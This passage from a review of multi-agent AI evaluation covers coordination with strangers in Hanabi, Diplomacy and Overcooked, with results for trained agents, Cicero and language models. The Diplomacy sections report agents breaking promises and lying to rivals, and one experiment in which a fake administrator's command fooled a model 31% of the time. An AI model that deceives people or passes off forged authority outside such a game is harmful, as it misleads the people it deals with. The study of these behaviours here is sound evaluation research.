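| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) was the leading learning method for Hanabi self-play at the time. Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent guesses whether it can play or discard each of its own cards. The four self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. Card prediction alone helped more than other-play alone, although nobody had designed it for playing with strangers.

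Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on telling one colour from another. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is just as arbitrary but still works however the colours are swapped.

#### How far to trust a cross-play score

Researchers usually get their "strangers" by running the same code several times with different random seeds. Real strangers would come from teams that each wrote their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much this matters. They wrote 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and discarded the 11 that did badly in self-play. The average score was 4.89 when agents from the same version played together and 4.85 when agents from different versions did.

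That supports using the easier procedure, at least for other-play in Yokai. But all the versions came from one team, and independent teams might also interpret a written description of the method differently. Wolski and colleagues also point out a statistical problem. If every agent plays every other, a few weak agents appear in a large share of the pairings, so the results are not independent. With twelve agents, the 132 off-diagonal cells come from only twelve training runs.

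A low cross-play score may also come from the training settings. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that if standard learning methods strongly reward the agent for varying its moves during training and remove the randomness afterwards, they do much better in cross-play than researchers had assumed. A tester who compares a new method with ordinary self-play should therefore tune both for cross-play. Otherwise the new method may win only because self-play was poorly tuned.

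### Off-belief learning

Other-play needs a list of the things that are interchangeable. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, found a way to do without one. Their method changes what an agent assumes about the reasons for its partner's past moves:

1. Start with a policy, π₀, that makes random moves.
2. Take a position in the middle of a game and estimate which cards the agent may be holding, on the assumption that π₀ made every move so far. A random player's red hint shows that a card is red, but it is no evidence that the card is playable, because a random player has no reasons.
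3. Draw one possible hand from this estimate and try a move. Simulate what follows, with both players now using the agent's current policy, π₁.
4. Adjust π₁ towards the moves that lead to higher scores, and repeat until it settles. The result is a level 1 agent.
5. Use level 1 in place of the random policy and go through the steps again to get level 2, and so on.

In a slightly simplified form, the value of a move a is:

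Q(a) = average over hands h drawn from B(π₀) of [r(h, a) + V(h, a, π₁)]

B(π₀) is the estimate from step 2, r is the immediate reward, and V is the reward still to come if everybody uses π₁ from then on. Ordinary self-play would use B(π₁) instead. The policy and the meaning of hints would then depend on each other, and training could settle on many different combinations of the two. Off-belief learning fixes the meaning of past moves in advance, so the best last move follows from the estimate, the best second-to-last move follows from that, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a small fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves, there is exactly one π₁, so every laboratory that runs the method correctly should get the same agent.

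The proof requires players to take turns. When two drivers choose a side of the road at the same time, there are no past moves to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can meet this requirement by ordering the two choices and hiding the first from the second player, but then the order can affect the result.

A small game from the same paper illustrates the method. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game and receive 1 point. Bob then either guesses the pet, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or takes 0.5 points without guessing. Self-play agents learn to signal with the light, but about half of them use it to mean "cat" and half "dog". Pairs from different runs score 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes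 match.

A level 1 Bob learns nothing from the light, since a random Alice would turn it on for either pet. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice expects this, so for her the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall, and any two level 1 agents get 5 points.

In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues tested the agents with themselves, with agents from other runs, and with a program trained to imitate human players:

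| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score is a useful baseline for judging Hanabi results because it shows that a team can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. The best self-play agents score only three or four points more, and SAD agents lost more than 20 points when their partner used different conventions.

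The other-play row shows how cross-play can mislead. In these experiments, other-play kept producing agents that use number hints to tell a partner to play a card, and they worked well with each other because they shared this habit. When Hu and colleagues paired the other-play agents with an agent that preferred colour hints, they averaged 4.05, while Level 4 agents averaged 21.78 with the same partner.

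Off-belief learning doesn't pick up a partner's habits during a game, which people do all the time. It also doesn't use the ten sample games that Bard and colleagues designed to test this kind of skill.

### Playing with people and their stand-ins

Cross-play is easy to run, but for many purposes it matters more how well an agent plays with people. In their 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues also tested their agents with 20 members of a board game club. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, without knowing how either worked. The average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play with such similar agents greatly overestimated how well it would do with people.

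People also find it hard to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi experts with more than 500 hours of play and two AI agents each played with a diverse range of partners under random usernames. Both agents outscored the experts. The experts had a clear lead only when they played with other experts, which suggests that part of their skill is knowing conventions that other experts share. However, the groups were small, and serious players rarely choose the two-player game.

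Human tests like these are expensive and hard to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with networks trained to predict human players' moves. The training data came from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on an online Hanabi site. Networks trained only to imitate lost all their lives in about 71% of three-player games, because one odd move took them into positions that the data didn't cover. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style, and that rate fell to 0.27%.

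Participants can study 3,079 of the human games, but the stand-ins stay on the organisers' server. Each entrant registers an experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. These are some of the first results:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
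| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions explained | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Pure imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The stand-ins with themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Agents trained by off-belief learning, without any human games, came within two points of the stand-ins' own score. This is a strong result, but it leaves the two-player test with little room to separate good agents from very good ones, much less than the three-player test has.

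DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, averaged 9.91 in the two-player test, but its median score was 0. At least half of its 100 games must have ended in zero, so the others averaged about 20. The overall average therefore reflects a mix of good games and complete failures rather than consistently mediocre play.

These results apply to real people only to the extent that the stand-ins play like them. The stand-ins' preferred move matches the human's move 63% of the time in two-player games and about 43% in three-player games. These rates are better than they sound, since many positions allow several sensible moves. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins directly against people. All the data also come from players who follow one community's conventions, the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that these are a large collection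 of techniques that players mix in different ways. But a beginner outside that community doesn't know any of them, so an agent's leaderboard score is weak evidence about how it would play with one.

### Language models at the table

Language models have learned a lot about Hanabi from their training data. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Those models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much weaker than today's.

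In one set-up of the experiment, the game software gave each model a list of what every card could still be. In another, the models had to keep their own notes. Without the list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. A Hanabi score therefore partly measures bookkeeping, so a tester who wants to measure cooperation should provide the list.

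Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. When a team loses its last life, Ramesh and colleagues let it keep its points, as Hu and colleagues did in their human test, but Bard and colleagues and Dizdarević and colleagues give it zero. In two-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues and about 6 in SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark.

Mixed teams of language models may fail less severely than mixed teams of trained agents. When Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini into teams of the weaker o4-mini, the mixed teams scored between what the two models achieved separately. This result covers only one pair of models, and more recent work is less encouraging.

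Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, argue that it's hard to tell why a team failed in full Hanabi. They instead used nine tiny games, each built around one difficulty, and told the models they would play with unfamiliar partners. In the cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. When GPT-5.2 was its partner, it decided that the light naturally meant "dog". Pairs of different models typically scored far below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

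GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% of the time after being told that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution that larger models missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

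Hayler and colleagues also made a version of the lever game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow on it. Players could sensibly coordinate on either. The models wrote programs to play the game. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher payoff. Hu and colleagues had excluded such labels from their lever game. Testers can't exclude them with language models, because every description of a game contains words that may suggest a choice.

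The researchers then found the same weakness in a reduced version of Hanabi, where most failures came from mismatched conventions. Typically, the player who received a hint assumed that every hinted card was one to play, but the player who gave the hint was not following that convention. The cause identified in the small games therefore still matters when players have many other things to think about.

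A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the same for every model, fixed the failures in the cat and dog game. It also reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of the nine games. But in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played, it made the models too cautious to try.

### What a Hanabi score can support

Few tests are better than Hanabi for checking whether an agent can coordinate with strangers in a familiar game. Scores are on a fixed scale with a maximum of 25, though some shuffles make that unreachable, and good play without conventions scores about 21. The simulator needs about 0.1 milliseconds per turn, so it can run 1,000 two-player games in under ten seconds. The agents usually need more computation than the simulator. Ramesh and colleagues ran only ten games for each combination of model and number of players, so few that luck can decide a close comparison.

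We can infer little about other games from the same evidence. Even small rule changes are mostly untested. The 2025 challenge covers two- and three-player games with the standard deck, without variants such as rainbow cards. Ramesh and colleagues found that training a small language model on Hanabi improved its results on some other tasks, but that finding concerns Hanabi as training material rather than as a test.

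Hanabi also excludes most of the ways people use language to cooperate. Players can't ask what a hint meant, propose a convention or apologise for a mistake. An agent's Hanabi score may therefore underestimate or overestimate how well it would cooperate in conversation, where it could ask questions such as "Do you want me to play this?"

The largest omission in Hanabi, as in any common-interest game, is conflict between the players' interests. The rules forbid false hints, and nobody would want to give one anyway. An agent could score a perfect 25 in every game with every partner and still betray its allies in a game that rewarded betrayal.

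## Testing with one mixed-motive game: Diplomacy

Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal. Each of the seven players wants to win alone, but none can get far without help from a rival. A good player therefore has to persuade others to cooperate and judge whom to trust.

### Rules and a worked example

Each player controls one of seven powers on a map of Europe just before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power starts with three or four units (armies and fleets), and gains or loses units as it gains or loses centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

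Players begin each turn by negotiating in private. They can promise anything, but their promises aren't binding. Everyone then submits orders at the same time. A unit may stay where it is, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit or help an army cross water. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so an attack succeeds only if the attacker has more support than the defender.

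This example adapts one in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024). A Russian fleet holds Sweden. Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and England has one in Norway, both next to Sweden. England promises to support a German attack on Sweden.

| England's actual order | Attacking strength | Defending strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Germany's attack | 2 | 1 | Germany takes Sweden |
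| Move to St Petersburg | 1 | 1 | The attack fails |
| Support Russia's defence | 1 | 2 | The attack fails |

Germany has to commit its fleet before it sees England's orders. If St Petersburg is empty, England can gain a centre there by breaking its promise. Keeping the promise gains England nothing this turn and leaves a stronger Germany next to Norway. England's main reason to keep its promise is that it may need Germany's help later.

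The attack can also fail when both players are honest. A support order has to specify the exact move it supports, so if Germany changes its mind and attacks Denmark, England's support for a move to Sweden does nothing. Allies have to coordinate as precisely as Hanabi players do, while also deciding whether to trust each other.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, the survivors share the points. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, use this rule, where C is the number of centres a player holds:

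score = C² / (sum of C² over all players)

Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres would score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven copies of one agent average 14.3% whether they cooperate well, badly or not at all. This average self-play score therefore doesn't measure how well an agent cooperates, whereas a self-play score in Hanabi at least shows that an agent can work with copies of itself.

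Some researchers call Diplomacy a zero-sum game because the total payoff is fixed, but any two players can both gain at the expense of the other five.

### Agents that play without messages

In no-press Diplomacy, also called Gunboat Diplomacy, players can't send messages and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate human players, using more than 150,000 games between people. Both this version and one trained further by self-play beat popular rule-based programs.

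SearchBot, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, combined imitation with planning. It used networks trained on human games to find plausible orders for every player, then searched among them using regret matching. In this method, the program simulates the turn many times and records the regret for each option, meaning how much better that option would have done than what it played. It then chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets. If three options have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it picks them with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. In later tests by Bakhtin and colleagues, one SearchBot playing with six DipNets scored 49.4%, while one DipNet playing with six SearchBots scored 0.8%.

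#### DORA

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an agent, DORA, without any human games. This is difficult because a player may have 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, which gives roughly 26¹⁷, or 10²⁴, combinations. DORA starts with a small set of candidates and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them. It then tries small local changes to the best candidates and adds any that do better to the set. One network learns from the results to propose orders, and another learns to evaluate positions.

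DORA's first test was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. This version is purely competitive, so self-play training has the same sound theoretical basis as in chess. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time.

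In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. The table includes a fourth agent, which used a similar learning method but started from networks trained on human games and kept considering human-like moves.

| The single agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | not tested | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | not tested | 1.1% |
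| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | see below |
| Agent started from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

These results don't show whether DORA or SearchBot is better. A single SearchBot did very badly among DORAs, and a single DORA scored below 14.3% among SearchBots, so a tester who ran only one of these experiments would have confidently picked a winner.

DORA's result with human-like opponents was mediocre. It scored above average in games with DipNets, but less than half of what SearchBot scored with them. These opponents were programs that had learned from people, not actual people, but in a later paper the same laboratory reported that an agent of this kind also did poorly in games with several human players.

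The clearest evidence about conventions comes from two separate training runs of DORA. One DORA scored 7.5% against six from the other run, and the reverse experiment gave 3.2%. If one run had produced a stronger agent, that agent should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, as the outsider. Both scored far below that, so the agents in each run had probably learned their own conventions, as separately trained Hanabi agents did. A mismatch in Hanabi hurts the whole team, but in Diplomacy the other six players gain from the outsider's loss.

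*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA as playing poorly with agents other than itself. The paper's own agent, Diplodocus, improved by self-play but was penalised for departing too far from human play. The same idea became part of Cicero.

### Cicero: planning and conversation together

Cicero was the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built it from a planning program, which chooses moves, and a language model, which writes messages about them. The two work together as follows:

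1. A network trained on human games predicts what each player is likely to do, given the board and the messages so far.
2. The planning program adjusts these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player in question, then chooses a good response for Cicero.
3. Cicero's planned orders, together with orders it would like its partner to give, form an "intent". The language model writes a message to fit this intent.
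4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's position.
5. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and finally plays its latest plan.

Step 2 assumes that people want to do well but also tend to play like other people. In simplified form, it predicts that a player will choose move a with a probability proportional to:

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

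Here τ(a) is the probability from the imitation network, Q(a) is the move's expected value to the player, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to imitation. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, but the moves' values are 0.1 and 0.3. With λ = 1, the prediction is 77% and 23%, close to how people play. With λ = 0.1, it is 35% and 65%, because the difference in value counts for more.

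Messages affect Cicero's plan through τ. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes that France and England stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and pulls back too. If England replies angrily, Cicero attacks. If England agrees only on condition that France leave two positions empty, Cicero pulls its fleet back but keeps its armies in place to defend.

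Cicero is designed to write messages that match its current plans. It usually does, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest. But it can change its plan after making a promise, and its filters may stop it from revealing an attack. It also considers only how a message will affect the current turn's moves, not how it will affect Cicero's relationship with the other player over the rest of the game.

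#### The league test

The researchers entered Cicero in an online league on the site webDiplomacy from August to October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. The players weren't told that one of their opponents was an AI agent, and no message during the games showed that anybody had noticed.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The paper also reports that Cicero more than doubled its opponents' average of 12.4%, but this adds little, because when one player in seven averages 25.8%, the other six must average (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%. The more useful comparison is with 14.3%, the average score each player would get if all seven performed equally.

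Cicero's average score of 0.258 comes from only 40 games. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average have a standard deviation of at most √(0.258 × 0.742) = 0.44, which would give a standard error of 7 percentage points. The real standard error is smaller because players can share the points in a game. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points is therefore good evidence that it was better than the average opponent, but only a rough measure of how much better.

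The league results also can't show how much Cicero's wins owed to good negotiation and how much to good moves, because Cicero sent messages in all its games.

### Were Cicero's wins due to communication?

Wongkamjan and colleagues investigated this in two experiments. In the first, Cicero agents played 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven agents could communicate and the other four stayed silent. The communicating agents sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games between people in the remaining 60.

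Communication made little difference. The best kind of message added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. A tester who doesn't rotate agents through the powers could therefore easily mistake the advantage of playing a stronger power for negotiating skill.

However, copies of Cicero play similarly, so each can predict the others fairly well without exchanging messages. Messages might matter more with people, whose plans are harder to guess.

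The second experiment had 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero agents in the other seats. The participants knew they were playing with a bot, but not which players it controlled. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. It won 20, which is clearly better than chance. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, though the difference for Italy was tiny.

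To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if a player made a move that wasn't in their plan after another player suggested it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. People and Cicero made attempts at about the same rate per message.

Cicero may have been less persuasive because it wrote worse messages, but players may also have listened less when they suspected they were talking to a bot. They became fairly good at spotting Cicero. They believed that 14.4% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. By the paper's counts, they also lied to it more often, marking about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies and about 2% of those to each other. The gap in persuasion might have been smaller in the original league,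 where players did not know about the bot.

Cicero seemed to keep its promises more often than people did. The researchers used a program to compare promised moves with actual orders. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough.

The title *More Victories, Less Cooperation* is fair only if cooperation means persuading people and building alliances with them. If it means keeping promises, Cicero may have cooperated more than the human players did. The experiments give good reason to think that tactics account for most of Cicero's success, but they don't establish how much its messages helped in games with people. A direct test would replace Cicero's messages with random ones in some of those games.

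### Language models as players

Cicero needed extensive specialised training. Researchers now also run general-purpose language models in Diplomacy, so many more people can use the game for testing.

For *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues wrote software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each tested model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Players had three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves, and games stopped after the in-game year 1925. The score added up the years France survived, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early.

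OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 at 40.6, while the small model Gemma-3-12B scored 29.4. These models are now well out of date. The design is more useful than the ranking, and it shows several ways a score can mislead.

A model's instructions can matter as much as the model. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small a prompt that urged it to attack, its wins as France rose from 3 out of 10 to 9 out of 10. A leaderboard based on a single prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits each model.

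When the researchers compared o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when the models could talk. This change of about 2.5 points could easily be luck, since the p-values in the paper imply a standard error of roughly 2.8. The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its friends, which would mean that cooperation lowered a Diplomacy score.

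Another part of the study tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One instance of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages, and another judged whether the next orders fulfilled them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. All four models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises of support, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of each other's way.

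Some of the broken promises that Duffy and colleagues call betrayals were probably mistakes. Between 6% and 14% of the tested models' orders were invalid, and support orders were a particular problem. A model that promises support and then writes the order wrongly looks the same in the data as one that planned to deceive its ally. The rates also can't be compared with those for Cicero, which are shares of all messages rather than of promises.

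*SPIN-Bench* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It first tests whether a model can play at all, with negotiation turned off and the other powers passive, before running games with two to five active agents. If a model can't capture territory from passive neighbours, its play in a full game is unlikely to reveal much about its intentions.

Persuasion scores have a similar problem, because they depend on which model is being persuaded. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had models try to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying succeeded 11% of the time and sending a fake administrator's command 31%, but the higher figure reflects how easily Mistral-Small was fooled rather than how well the other model negotiated.

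*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose moves in games without messages and tested one copy against six copies of each opponent. It averaged 23.0% across a pool that included Cicero without its planning search. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) instead studies the conversation. It uses a language model to label tactics such as reassuring an ally, then examines how they relate to success. This can reveal differences in how people and models negotiate that a final score would not show.

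### What a Diplomacy score can support

A win in Diplomacy shows that an agent gained more territory than its rivals, but not whether it did so by being a reliable ally, betraying one or moving its units well. A cooperative agent may even look weak. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* (2026) reports that in games run by Good Start Labs, the company behind *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Claude often "stubbornly" chose peace over victory. This is poor play under the standard rules, but a tester looking for a trustworthy negotiator might prefer it.

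*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changes the rules to make cooperation more visible. Each year, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to maximise their own points rather than beat everyone else. Two neighbours that each have five centres and five units earn nothing. If both cut down to two units, each earns three points a year, though either could then be tempted to rearm and attack. Unlike in standard Diplomacy, the players' total points can rise, so the total gives some indication of how well the group cooperated. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses the variant to study communication between agents.

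The standard game also supports only a narrow claim about partners. Cicero learned from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy, then played people on the same site. Its opponents were new to it, but they came from the community whose games it had trained on. They also played a fast version, and the researchers expected longer negotiations to be harder. The league is therefore good evidence about playing a familiar game with new partners from a familiar community. It is much weaker evidence about playing with people who are new to Diplomacy, and almost no evidence about other kinds of negotiation, such as negotiating a lease.

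Changing the map would test a little more. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a simplified version set in ancient China, with 46 territories and 27 supply centres. Openings memorised from the European map don't help there. But the players still compete for territory with simultaneous orders, so several such maps would be near-duplicates in a suite. The negotiation scenarios in Concordia differ much more from one another.

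Defenders of Diplomacy can reply that variety is of little use if every game in a suite is easy. An agent in a small social dilemma may only have to choose between cooperating and defecting, whereas in Diplomacy it has to find a plan that benefits an ally, explain it, and notice when the ally's moves contradict its words, all with several people at once. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Human opponents also bring expectations that a designer might not think to program. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and one of Cicero's developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of Austria's home centres early in a game, which players would often take as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. He credits Diplodocus with raising the level of skill in Gunboat Diplomacy.

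This is a good reason to use Diplomacy, especially for finding failures that appear only in long negotiations with people. But a game can require a skill from human players without requiring it from a machine. Long-term trust is supposed to be central to Diplomacy, yet Cicero did very well without modelling how its messages would affect a relationship beyond the current turn. A tester who chooses the game because it involves trust and persuasion therefore has to measure both directly, by recording plans before negotiation and checking promises against orders.

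## Choosing the partners an agent is tested with

Cicero played whoever entered the league, but most testers have to assemble a pool of partners themselves. They need to decide which partners their claim is about, build a pool that resembles them, and check that its members differ from one another. They should also keep the pool away from the agent until the test, and compare the results with games played by people.

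A company that makes a kitchen assistant for the public needs to test it with beginners, experts and people who insist on doing things their own way. A company whose warehouse robots will work alongside a competitor's robots needs to test them with other firms' software, and may not need human partners.

Overcooked is a good game for studying these choices because researchers have tried almost every kind of partner in it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination.

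### Imitated cooks and real ones

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the research version of the game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. There are five standard kitchens, or layouts:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way.
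- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a loop without colliding.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 usable games between people on each layout and split them into two sets. They trained a network on each set to imitate the players. One imitator was available as a training partner, and they held out the other, the "human proxy", for testing.

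The researchers then compared agents trained by self-play, in a population of three, or with the first imitator. The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners. With the human proxy, they struggled to match even the plain imitator, while the agents trained with the imitator did much better. The proxy's clumsiness explains only part of the low scores, because an agent trained directly with the proxy, to see what was achievable, also far outscored the self-play agents.

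Next, 60 people recruited online each played all five layouts with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the imitator had the highest average score on three layouts and scored about the same as the better of the other agents on the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01), but the effect was weaker than with the proxy.

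These figures leave out 41 games. In many of them, participants had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them is reasonable if the claim is about people who are trying to cooperate. But members of the public also test the limits of new machines, so a company with a public product should report both results.

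Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect was weaker because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving area even when somebody was standing in it. People learned to keep out of the way, but the imitation model couldn't learn during a game. If this is right, testing with the imitation model made self-play agents look worse than they are with people.

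### Unfamiliar habits or unfamiliar situations

An imitator moves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with one encounters more situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this variety, rather than the imitator's resemblance to a person, explained their results. They thought this unlikely, but *OvercookedV2* provides evidence that unfamiliar situations cause many of the failures.

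The paper illustrates the idea with a variation on the cat and dog game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light either of two bulbs. An odd-numbered bulb always means one pet and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can guess correctly without sharing any convention with Alice. Self-play agents still failed with partners they hadn't trained with, because each Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

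To test whether something similar happens in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from unusual starting positions. They collected these positions by pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state of the game. Each agent then practised from the saved positions with a copy of itself. The agents never trained together, so they couldn't develop shared habits.

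| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Extra positions: self-play | Extra positions: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra positions almost eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play on Forced Coordination, and cross-play scores more than doubled on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The paper concludes that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

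That conclusion seems too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents still scored 71 and 44 fewer points with strangers than with copies of themselves. Some of this gap could come from real differences in convention, such as which way to walk around the loop. The experiment is good evidence about why agents fail, but the extra positions came from games with earlier versions of the test partners, so it doesn't show how well this training would work with partners from elsewhere.

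The new layouts in *OvercookedV2* make conventions matter more. In some of them, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the wrong dish costs points. On one of the simplest layouts, agents trained with extra positions scored 156 with copies of themselves and −17 with unfamiliar partners.

A tester who claims to measure coordination should find out why an agent failed, even though the reason won't matter to someone who only wants the task done. The tester can use the same method of training the agent from extra positions. If that fixes the problem, the agent mainly needed more varied practice.

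### What each source of partners misses

| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training runs | Strangers at almost no cost | Habits that differ from those shared by every run |
| Earlier checkpoints | Less skilled partners | Mistakes typical of human beginners |
| Scripted bots | Behaviour that the tester can vary on purpose | Anything the programmer didn't think of |
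| Imitation models | Human habits, in as many games as needed | Learning during a game, and play that is rare in the recordings |
| People | The partners that matter for most products | Exact repetition, and people who don't volunteer for studies |

There is some evidence that checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved partway through training, can stand in for people of different skill levels. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell, from their agent's internal state, whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. When they applied the classifier to games with human partners, the people it classified as late checkpoints reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the relationship was loose.

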